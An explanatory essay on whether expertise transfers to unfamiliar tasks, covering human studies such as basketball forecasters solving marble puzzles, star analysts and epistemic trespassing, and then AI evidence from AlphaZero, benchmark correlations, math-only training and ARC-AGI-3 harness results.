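Most training studies follow beginners for a few weeks or months. Experts who leave their field have practised for years, and many presumably have considerable general ability too. If people ever carry skill over to unfamiliar work, experts should. But a surgeon who goes into politics changes her task, colleagues and goals at once, so it's hard to say why she does well or badly. A cleaner test gives experts the same problem twice, once in the terms of their own field and once in other terms.

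### Basketball and marbles

In the play-offs of the NBA, the American professional basketball league, the first team to win four games wins a series of up to seven. Anyone who gives a probability for each game has therefore implicitly given one for the series, which takes some arithmetic to work out. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 65 per cent chance of winning each of its four home games and a 45 per cent chance in each of its three away games. Those figures imply a 64.1 per cent chance of winning the series, so if he says 60 per cent, his error is 4.1 percentage points. This error measures the consistency of his forecasts with one another rather than their accuracy.

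*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) uses forecasts that the sports network ESPN collected from its basketball writers, commentators, analysts and executives between 2013 and 2015. The 165 experts filled in 1,480 forms, and 1,010 of these included a probability for the series. In 2014, 357 readers of an ESPN blog filled in 410 of the same forms. The experts' median error was 5 points and their average error was 6.8, compared with 10 and 12.9 for the readers.

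The experts weren't clearly better than the readers at predicting who would win. On the 11 games that both groups forecast, the experts' average squared error was 0.318 and the readers' was 0.341, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving each team a 50% chance in every game would have scored 0.25, better than either group, although both groups were unlucky that the underdog won both series. The experts did have a good sense of how the chances of winning single games determine the chances of winning a series.

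Six months after the 2015 play-offs, the same ESPN editor sent the experts a puzzle about seven jars, each holding 100 marbles, with the numbers of black and red marbles stated. One marble is drawn from each jar in order. The experts had to give the chance that at least four would be black and name the jar most likely to supply the fourth marble of the same colour. This is the play-off problem with jars in place of games. Green and colleagues set the number of marbles of each colour to match the percentages that each expert had given for a real series, so the experts had already solved the same problems when predicting the play-offs.

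Of the 119 experts who received the puzzle, 44 answered at least one of these problems, which gave 143 pairs of answers to compare.

| | Basketball | Jars and marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probability | 6.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Answers within 5 points | 54% | 28% |
| Answers within 10 points | 81% | 44% |
| Correct choice of the likeliest result | 59% | 47% |

The average error doubled, and it would have been 4.3 points lower if everyone had copied the percentage of black marbles in the first jar. The experts who had been most consistent about basketball were not much better than the rest with marbles. Among the 31 who finished all four of their own problems, errors on the two tasks correlated at 0.08, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

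A fifth problem, the same for everyone, had 95 black marbles and 5 red ones in every jar. Black loses only if at least four of the seven marbles are red, which happens about once in 5,000 tries, so the right answer is over 99.98 per cent. Sixty per cent of the experts said 95 per cent, and only 27 per cent said 99 or 100. Green and colleagues conclude that the experts had a feel for basketball series but no real grasp of the probability behind them.

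Green and colleagues admit several limits. The experts chose the percentages for basketball but were given them for marbles, and choosing the numbers may make it easier to combine them. An expert might even have started with a view of the series and picked percentages for the games to fit. The draws from the jars are also independent, while an expert may believe that a team that has just lost is more likely to lose again. Green and colleagues show that strong beliefs of this kind don't fit most of the forecasts. The experts were unpaid and may not have tried hard, but they took about nine minutes on average, and the quicker half did about as well as the slower half. Most importantly, the study tested only one change of setting for one kind of problem. Green and colleagues suspect that other skills, such as recognising patterns, would transfer better to a new setting.

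The experts improved, choosing the most likely result correctly 35 per cent of the time in their first two problems and 56 per cent in the next two, which was about as well as they had done with basketball. Green and colleagues then gave the same jars to 124 people recruited online, and set the pay so that the recruits' early answers were as good as the experts'. The recruits began at 36 per cent and didn't improve. The experts' errors about the probability of winning also fell by more than the recruits', but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

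This looks like faster learning, the study's most interesting result for anyone who cares about general competence. But the result is uncertain because, as Green and colleagues say, the two groups may have differed in education or interest as well as in knowledge of basketball. The abstract of their February 2016 draft presented the faster learning as a main finding, while the abstract of the published version of *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* mentions only the fall in performance.

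### Bidders, footballers and grandmasters

Economists had already tested professionals with laboratory games that resemble their work. Green and colleagues review three groups of these experiments, and the results conflict within each group.

When builders bid for a contract, none of them knows exactly how much they will spend on the work. The builder with the lowest estimate tends to win, often because he has underestimated the cost, and then he loses money. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a careful bidder adds a margin to allow for it. In 1989 Douglas Dyer and his colleagues reported that experienced construction executives left too small a margin in laboratory auctions, just as students did. They suggested that the executives had learned rules of thumb that worked on real contracts but not in the laboratory.

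Later interviews with executives suggested a simpler explanation. A builder who bids too low can often amend or withdraw the bid after winning, so the executives didn't need to avoid the winner's curse at work and probably had no skill at it to carry over. Sports card dealers may be a better test because they regularly buy unopened packs without knowing what is inside. In similar auctions at a card show, they bid more cautiously than other visitors.

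Footballers need to be unpredictable when they take penalties, since a goalkeeper will soon learn to stop a player who always shoots left. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professional footballers play a card game that rewards the same kind of unpredictability, and reported in 2008 that they played it almost perfectly. John Wooders analysed the same data and concluded that they hadn't. In another experiment with the same game, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that professionals did as badly as anyone else and didn't notice that the game resembled penalties. It's also uncertain whether footballers choose well on the pitch, because the statistical tests on real penalties are too weak to detect moderate mistakes.

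Chess grandmasters are used to working backwards from a position they want to reach, and the centipede game seems to call for the same skill. Suppose the first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the second, or pass. If she passes, the second player can take $8 and leave $2, or pass, and the sums keep doubling for a fixed number of turns. Whoever moves last will do best by taking the money, so the player before should take it first. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should take the $4 immediately. In one study, all 26 grandmasters did so when playing other grandmasters, but in another, all 16 passed on the first move.

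A grandmaster who passes may still understand the reasoning. Both players end up richer if they pass for a few turns, and she may trust her opponent to see that too. Players can't both gain this way in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. We can't learn much about transfer from either result, because the 16 who passed may have had the skill and decided not to use it, and the builders may never have had it. Green and colleagues avoided the problem with the builders by first checking that their experts had the skill in basketball.

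### Stars who change employers

An analyst at an investment bank studies the companies in one industry and advises clients on those companies' shares. If she joins another bank, she usually keeps the same industry, clients and city, so the move should make little difference to her work. Boris Groysberg and his colleagues found that 85 per cent of the people they interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on her employer.

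Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 analysts at 78 banks whom clients had voted among the best in their industries between 1988 and 1996. Of those who changed banks, 46 per cent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and hadn't recovered five years later.

Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because an analyst at the top of the rankings can only stay there or go down, and banks like to hire people at their peak. But the size of the fall depended on the kind of move. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a 2008 paper by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, reports that it was largest for analysts who moved to weaker banks or moved alone. Analysts who moved between similar banks did worse for two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or took their team along, showed no significant decline. If stars'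 tendency to fall back from a peak were the only cause, all of these groups should have fallen.

Colleagues and equipment therefore seem to have contributed to the analysts' success. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that his old assistant could have found in under an hour. When clients voted, they also considered how quickly an analyst responded to them, which depends partly on her staff. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts performed better when they had more good colleagues. However, the analysts chose when and where to move, and the performance of some who went to weaker banks may already have been declining.

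This is a problem for anyone who uses a record of success as evidence of ability. The analysts hardly changed domain, yet on average their records still overstated what they could do elsewhere. A successful manager who moves to a different industry loses both her colleagues and much of her relevant knowledge.

Some people change careers and succeed again. For the thesis *Transition Expertise*, Connolly (2011) interviewed athletes who had become national coaches or heads of sporting bodies, musicians who had come to run conservatoires or faculties, and business people who had reached senior posts. They described using knowledge and ways of working from their first careers in their later ones, often by analogy. Many had trained broadly and tried several domains when young. Fernand Gobet, who supervised the thesis, has also reviewed training studies and reported almost no far transfer.

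These findings are consistent because most of the moves were to related fields. A former athlete who runs a sporting body still knows the sport, its people and its rules. The interviews also have survivorship bias, since Connolly chose only people whose moves had worked, and those people may overestimate how much analogy helped them.

### Early breadth among top performers

If practice in several domains makes people better at learning, those who practised several when young should do well later. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players developed. It covers 34,839 people in 19 datasets, according to the news site Silicon Canals.

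The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. Outstanding children had usually concentrated on one discipline and improved quickly. Adults who reached the very top had more often practised several disciplines when young and had at first improved more slowly than their rivals.

Güllich and colleagues suggest that experience of several disciplines may make people better learners, which would be a form of transfer. They also suggest that it gives children a better chance of finding the discipline that suits them and makes injury or burnout less likely. Neither of these benefits would involve transfer of skill. For example, a tennis champion who also played football as a child may have gained nothing from it except learning that she preferred tennis.

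The review can't show whether breadth caused the success because, as Silicon Canals points out, nobody assigned children at random to one sport or three. Comparing only people near the top is also a problem, because a runner who got there after spending half her childhood on other sports may have needed more talent than one who only ran. Breadth would then be a sign of talent, not its source. In RPTU's press release *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, Güllich advises supporting children in two or three disciplines, which may be good advice. The release also mentions Einstein's violin, but nobody knows whether playing it helped his physics.

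### Forecasters outside their specialty

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on questions both inside and outside their specialties. In research he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living gave probabilities for thousands of events over nearly two decades. For example, they might estimate how likely a country's economy was to grow faster, grow more slowly or carry on as before.

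The specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. Both groups did better than students who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

The experts probably did as well outside their specialties as inside them because most had little specialist forecasting skill to lose, rather than because their skill transferred. If years of studying the Soviet Union don't help someone predict its future, she will do no worse when the question is about Canada. Still, the experts did beat the students, so they probably had some useful general knowledge, such as how rarely governments fall in a given year. Experts who explained everything by one big idea even made worse long-term forecasts inside their specialties than outside, perhaps because they knew enough to find support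 for whatever they already believed.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran forecasting tournaments that give better evidence of a skill that works across subjects. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about elections, wars, epidemics and markets, and the organisers called the top 2 per cent "superforecasters". Most weren't specialists in the subjects they forecast. In a typical year, about 70 per cent of superforecasters stayed in the top group, which would be almost impossible by luck. But the organisers also put them in teams together, which helped them. All the questions came in the same form and had clear answers, usually within a year, so forecasting of this kind may itself be a domain. Success in it doesn't show that someone would quickly learn an unrelated task, such as handling customs forms.

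### How much a star's record tells us

Suppose that skill in one field correlates at 0.3 with skill in another. This is an assumption, since nobody knows the figure for most pairs of fields, but it lies within the wide range that the marble study allows. The best estimate of someone's skill in the second field is the correlation multiplied by his skill in the first. For a person three standard deviations above average, that gives

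0.3 × 3 = 0.9

About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average in a given field. If someone at that level is expected to be 0.9 standard deviations above average in a second field, they should be ahead of about 82 per cent of people there, which is good but usually not outstanding.

If skill in both fields follows a bell curve, such people's skill in the second field has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. Roughly one in six will be below average there. About one in 70 will be as exceptional as in the first field, which is ten times the rate in the general population. So it isn't surprising that a few people excel at two things, or that Muehlhauser knew good managers who reasoned badly outside work.

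The 0.9 is measured from the average of the whole population, most of whom have no training in the second field. If the average doctor is two standard deviations better at medicine than the public, our star chemist is still far behind that doctor. A record of success is also an imperfect measure of skill, as the star analysts show. If the record correlates at only 0.7 with the person's real skill in the first field, the estimate falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.6.

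### What hiring tests predict

Employers can also judge someone for unfamiliar work by giving him a test of general mental ability. Psychologists judge a test by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and how well they later do the job.

For decades, researchers generally considered ability tests among the best available predictors of job performance. 80,000 Hours' *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.84, depending on the job and how researchers measured performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that the usual estimates were considerably too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

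An employer sees only how the people it hired perform. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will be similar, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. If applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. But in most of the studies, the employer tested existing staff it had chosen in some other way. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the correlation needed little correction, though earlier researchers often made a large one.

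The older estimates in the table come from an influential review that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998.

| What the employer uses | Older estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same questions about the job and marks the answers on a fixed scale. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* highlights the finding that such interviews may now be the best predictor. Critics reply that Sackett and colleagues went too far in dropping the corrections and didn't allow for the greater value of ability tests in complex jobs. The dispute isn't over, but a 2024 meta-analysis of studies from this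 century doesn't favour the old figures. It put the validity of ability tests at only 0.22.

The order in the table could change for work that is new to the applicant. A job knowledge test would show only that a newcomer to customs doesn't know the tariff code, while an ability test doesn't require her to know it. General ability also seems to matter most while people are learning. According to 80,000 Hours, ability scores correlate at about 0.74 with how much people learn in job training. This figure depends on the same kind of correction and is probably too high as well.

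80,000 Hours also describes two employers that stopped selecting people by ability. At a US Steel plant in Pennsylvania, apprentices then learned less and dropped out more often. In Washington, new police officers struggled with their training, and detectives solved a smaller share of murders. The steel plant is the better example, because murders in Washington rose steeply in the same period, which would have made them harder to solve whoever the police hired.

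Years of experience barely predict job performance, but they aren't the same as a record of success. Chloe's manager has four good reviews, and Sackett's correlation of 0.07 is for years of experience, so it gives him no reason to ignore them. If a record in another field does correlate at 0.3 with performance in the new job, it is about as useful as an ability test. The test is usually cheaper, and it doesn't depend on the applicant's former colleagues.

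An employer can also use both the record and the test. Suppose each correlates at 0.3 with skill in the new job, and they correlate at 0.3 with each other. We should expect someone three standard deviations above average on both to be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in the job. If he has the same record but an average test score, the estimate is 0.7. Even the first applicant would be a riskier choice than someone who has already done the job well.

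### Epistemic trespassing

An employer can test an applicant or watch her work for a few weeks, but people who hear a famous physicist talk about economics on television can do neither. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, discusses experts who pass judgement on matters outside their competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace and went on to claim that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. When medical researchers tested the claims and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

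Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack one or both. He thinks trespassing is common even among careful scholars, because many questions belong to several fields. A philosopher who argues that people have free will may draw only on her own subject, but neuroscientists and psychologists have evidence that bears on the question. Ballantyne says she should be less confident in her answer if she knows this and hasn't studied their work, unless she has a good defence.

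An expert who judges another field could argue that the field has nothing relevant to offer. That is fair to say of astrology, but outsiders often dismiss a field because they don't understand it. She could also argue that her own evidence settles the question, but then she needs to explain why well-informed people are still arguing about it. Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that her skills carry over. He suggests that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has called philosophy useless, may believe that scientific training has taught him all the critical thinking philosophy requires.

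Ballantyne answers this defence with research on transfer. Small changes of context often stop people from using what they know, so success in one field is weak evidence of success in another. Trespassers also usually have no record in the new field. If a classical pianist claims he can play jazz without having studied it, we should ask him to play some. General habits of good thinking also depend on knowledge of the subject. It's good advice to consider other explanations, but someone new to a field may not know enough to think of any.

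Skill carries over more reliably to a neighbouring field than to a distant one. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and school pupils tried to work out from contradictory documents what had happened at the Battle of Lexington in 1775. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods still did better than the pupils because they asked who had written each document and why.

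Trespassers may not notice that they lack the expertise to judge a question. An outsider with no record in a field and little feedback has no good way to check her own judgement, however modest she is. Ballantyne also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge of it. This is a weaker part of his case, since other researchers have since argued that much of the effect is a statistical artefact, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

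### When an outsider deserves a hearing

Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne focuses on the harms of trespassing and hardly considers its benefits. It also raises the problem of who decides which group owns a question. Both complaints are reasonable. Ballantyne himself mentions the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who apologised for writing his 1944 book on biology. That book helped to interest James Watson and Francis Crick in the gene.

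Ballantyne could reply that he objects to confident opinions about other people's subjects, not to looking into them. Watson and Crick didn't have to trust Schrödinger's biology to find his questions interesting. An outsider's idea can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong, as long as insiders can test it with little effort or money. Acting on the idea before anyone has tested it, as people did when they took the vitamins Pauling recommended, requires a better reason.

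Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. They add that an outsider also needs to know whom to defer to, and on what. For example, a statistician may be right that a medical trial used the wrong formula, since she has spotted such mistakes many times and the skill works the same way in medicine. But she would do well to ask doctors whether the mistake changes how they should treat patients.

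The insiders' record also matters. Where insiders get fast, clear feedback, as surgeons do on whether a patient survives the operation, an outsider who disagrees with them is probably wrong. Tetlock's specialists knew a lot about their subjects, but this did little to improve their predictions, so an outsider with a good forecasting record may deserve more weight than they do. This applies only to forecasts, because the specialists still knew far more than the outsider about what had already happened.

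Ballantyne's solution is for experts who trespass on another field to work with a colleague from that field. The colleague can supply evidence and criticism, which gives the outsider what Ballantyne calls an "easement", the legal term for a right to cross someone else's land. The colleague can also tell the outsider which of her skills apply, much like the hint that helped students with the tumour problem.

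Ballantyne's examples of questions that belong to several fields include what killed the dinosaurs. The physicist Luis Alvarez helped answer it with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists. Walter knew which layer of clay dated from the extinction, and the others knew how to measure the tiny amounts of iridium in it. Iridium is rare on the Earth's surface but more common in asteroids. The team found far more iridium than they expected, and in 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth.

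Having a partner from the other field isn't always enough, though. Pauling needed one who was likely to tell him he was wrong, but he wrote his best-known papers on vitamin C and cancer with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon who already believed in the treatment.

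## Judging AI systems by unfamiliar tasks

A good result on an unfamiliar task is harder to interpret for an AI system than for a person. An employer knows roughly what a job applicant has studied, but outsiders usually don't know what an AI system was trained on, and its training may have included far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime.

### One method, three players

The training of AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, is well documented. David Silver and his colleagues gave the program the rules of chess but no openings and no records of human games. A neural network estimated which moves were good and who was winning, and a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead. The program played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search had chosen. A better network made the search stronger,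 which gave the network better moves to learn from. After about nine hours and 44 million games of this training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 28 and drew the rest.

The same method produced systems that beat the leading programs at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting each from random settings. The chess network couldn't have made a move in shogi, because its inputs and outputs fitted an 8-by-8 board and shogi uses a 9-by-9 board.

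The name "AlphaZero" therefore refers to both a fairly general learning method and three players, each as narrow as Deep Blue. Chollet would call the players skill programs. Together they have coverage, like Chloe's. DeepMind didn't report whether a network trained on chess would learn shogi faster than an untrained one, so we can't tell from these results whether skill transfers between games.

The method was limited too, because it needed a clear result at the end of each game and exact rules, so that it could simulate millions of games. It also learned slowly by Chollet's standard. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person about 5,000 years at an hour a game, without sleep.

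### When training covers almost everything

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to judge because one network does all the tasks. The network first learns to predict text from much of the internet, along with books and computer code, and its developers then train it further on selected tasks. The model can then draft a contract, explain a proof and repair a program.

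That breadth is impressive, but the training data contain huge numbers of contracts, proofs and programs. The model may have learned each kind of work separately, or learning from programs may have helped it with contracts. Its answers could look the same either way, as Chloe's four reviews do.

In 2023, Tom McCoy and his colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do the same arithmetic equally well in a familiar and an unfamiliar formula. They asked it to multiply a number by nine-fifths and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and to multiply by seven-fifths and add 31, which is no harder but has no common use. GPT-4 did much better with the first formula. Someone who had learned to multiply and add would do about equally well with both, so the first formula's familiarity must have helped. When they tested a later model, OpenAI's o1, it had improved most on rare versions of common tasks,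 but it still did better when the answer was a likely piece of text.

This comparison works only if testers can find a rare task equivalent to a common one. Nobody knows what the rare equivalent of drafting a contract would be.

### Scores that rise together

Another approach is to compare models' scores across benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models that do well on one generally do well on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that one dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on a set of common benchmarks. In humans, the general factor of intelligence typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on cognitive tests.

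Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did a similar analysis in November 2025. He also found one main dimension, which he interpreted as general capability. He called the second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. They were good at long tasks that involve using software, and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

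The main dimension is useful for predicting how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, but it doesn't prove transfer. Part of the reason is that these samples mix very different models. Suppose half the models in a sample belong to an old generation that averages 40 points in both mathematics and law, and the other half to a new generation that averages 80 in both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10. The variance between generations is 400 and the variance within them is 100, so the correlation across the whole sample is

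400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8

A new generation of AI models might be better at both mathematics and law because they learned to reason from mathematics, or because their developer bought more mathematics problems and more legal documents to train them on. Similarly, a rich company that sends its clerks on every course will have clerks who are better at both payroll and bookings than a poor company's clerks, even if none of them learns especially fast.

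### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether learning mathematics helps a model with other subjects, researchers have to train it on mathematics alone, then compare it with the same model before that training. Maggie Huan and her colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025).

Huan and colleagues began with more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little in other domains. But the models differed in many other ways, so the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics by different methods.

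In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also did better in other domains, including some far from mathematics, while the copies trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities.

Huan and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning had greatly changed the models' internal workings and choice of words, even on subjects unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning had left both mostly unchanged. This makes sense because a model that copies someone else's solutions has to adopt that writer's habits, while one that learns from its own successful attempts stays closer to what it already does.

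Tianzhe Chu and colleagues had found a similar contrast in January 2025 by changing the rules of a task after training. In one experiment, they trained a model to navigate city streets using instructions such as "go north", then tested it with instructions such as "turn left". Before training, its accuracy with the new instructions was about 81 per cent. Reinforcement learning with the old instructions raised this to about 92 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to about 1 per cent, an extreme case of negative transfer.

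These experiments show that the training method matters a lot, and that the subject of the training matters less than one might expect. They don't show that reinforcement learning teaches a model new domains. Qwen3-14B had already been trained on text about science and programming, and the later training on mathematics may have taught it to make better use of that material. That would resemble the hint in the tumour experiment, which helped people apply a story they already knew.

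In a June 2025 paper, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in six domains and tested them across all six. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only after training in those domains. Models' initial training includes far more material from the first three domains, so the benefit seems to have spread mainly to subjects the models had already covered.

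A cleaner experiment also controls the original training. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch, some on text alone and others on text and computer code. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent in relative terms, and scores for programming twelvefold. The far transfer was real but much smaller than the direct benefit, roughly the pattern that brain-training researchers found in people before correcting for placebo effects. A language model has no expectations about its training that could cause a placebo effect, so this small gain is easier to believe.

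### Games without instructions

Controlled training is too expensive to repeat for every leading model, and outsiders can't do it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, instead tries to keep the test out of the training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that the foundation's studio made for this purpose.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They require only the sort of knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

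The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked pairs of games by asking whether one program could solve both with at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so training a model on the public games is of limited help.

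Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game met this rule, so a typical person might not be able to finish them all. The rule also favours people, because it excluded any game that suited a machine but that none of the human testers could finish.

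For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

(moves the human needed ÷ moves the AI needed)²

Thinking doesn't count as a move. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

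When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent. It could have earned that score by finishing only the first level of about four of the test's 55 games, as efficiently as a person.

That figure also depends on which human the model is compared with. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 in March, when the standard was the second-best of ten players. The foundation's April paper uses the middle player among those who completed the level, which is probably why the score doubled. Even this standard is fairly demanding, since it excludes everyone who got stuck.

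### From half a per cent to nearly full marks

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one version of the test and 99.9 per cent on another.

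Both versions used the same games but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, passes the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is a minimal one that works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but its private reasoning disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when too much builds up.

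ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol took the test with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

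Oddly, Astra did worse in the table at low effort than at none with the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, much of the difference between the two columns is due to memory.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the Standard harness makes a model forget its reasoning after each move, while the human players could remember theirs.

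OpenAI had already made a similar complaint in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its overall score with these settings as 38.3 per cent, about five times the official 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling, so its starting figure was probably higher than 7.8 per cent, and the two tests may not have been identical.

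Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for this benchmark. He ruled out harnesses built for the games or containing knowledge of their format. An earlier experiment shows why. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness supplied a strategy that worked only for some kinds of game, so much of the skill in the successful game belonged to the people who wrote the harness.

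### Learning new games or training for them

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even when machines could finish the games. It now reports that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game.

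Astra also developed a shorthand for its notes, a sort of algebra for objects, positions and rules, and used it to plan a series of moves. This habit helps in many games, much as Ben's list of mistakes helps in many jobs.

However, the count of moves leaves out everything Astra did before it saw the test. Chollet's definition of intelligence compares skill with all the relevant experience behind it. The foundation itself explains how a developer can reduce the need to learn during the test. The developer asks a model to invent thousands or millions of similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, and then trains it on the successful reasoning. If the practice tasks cover the range of possible tasks densely enough, each test task will closely resemble one of them, and the model will have little left to work out even though the private tasks remain secret.

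The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that its two earlier sets of ARC puzzles ended up in AI training data, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the instructions hadn't mentioned colours. Its training data must have included the puzzles or discussion of them.

Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3's games since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results that may show how much this matters. They come from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, but by a much smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but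 it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some of the ARC games. He is right that a single game proves little. The difference in the size of the gains is better evidence, but the two benchmarks have different scales, so a large gain on one needn't correspond to a large gain on the other.

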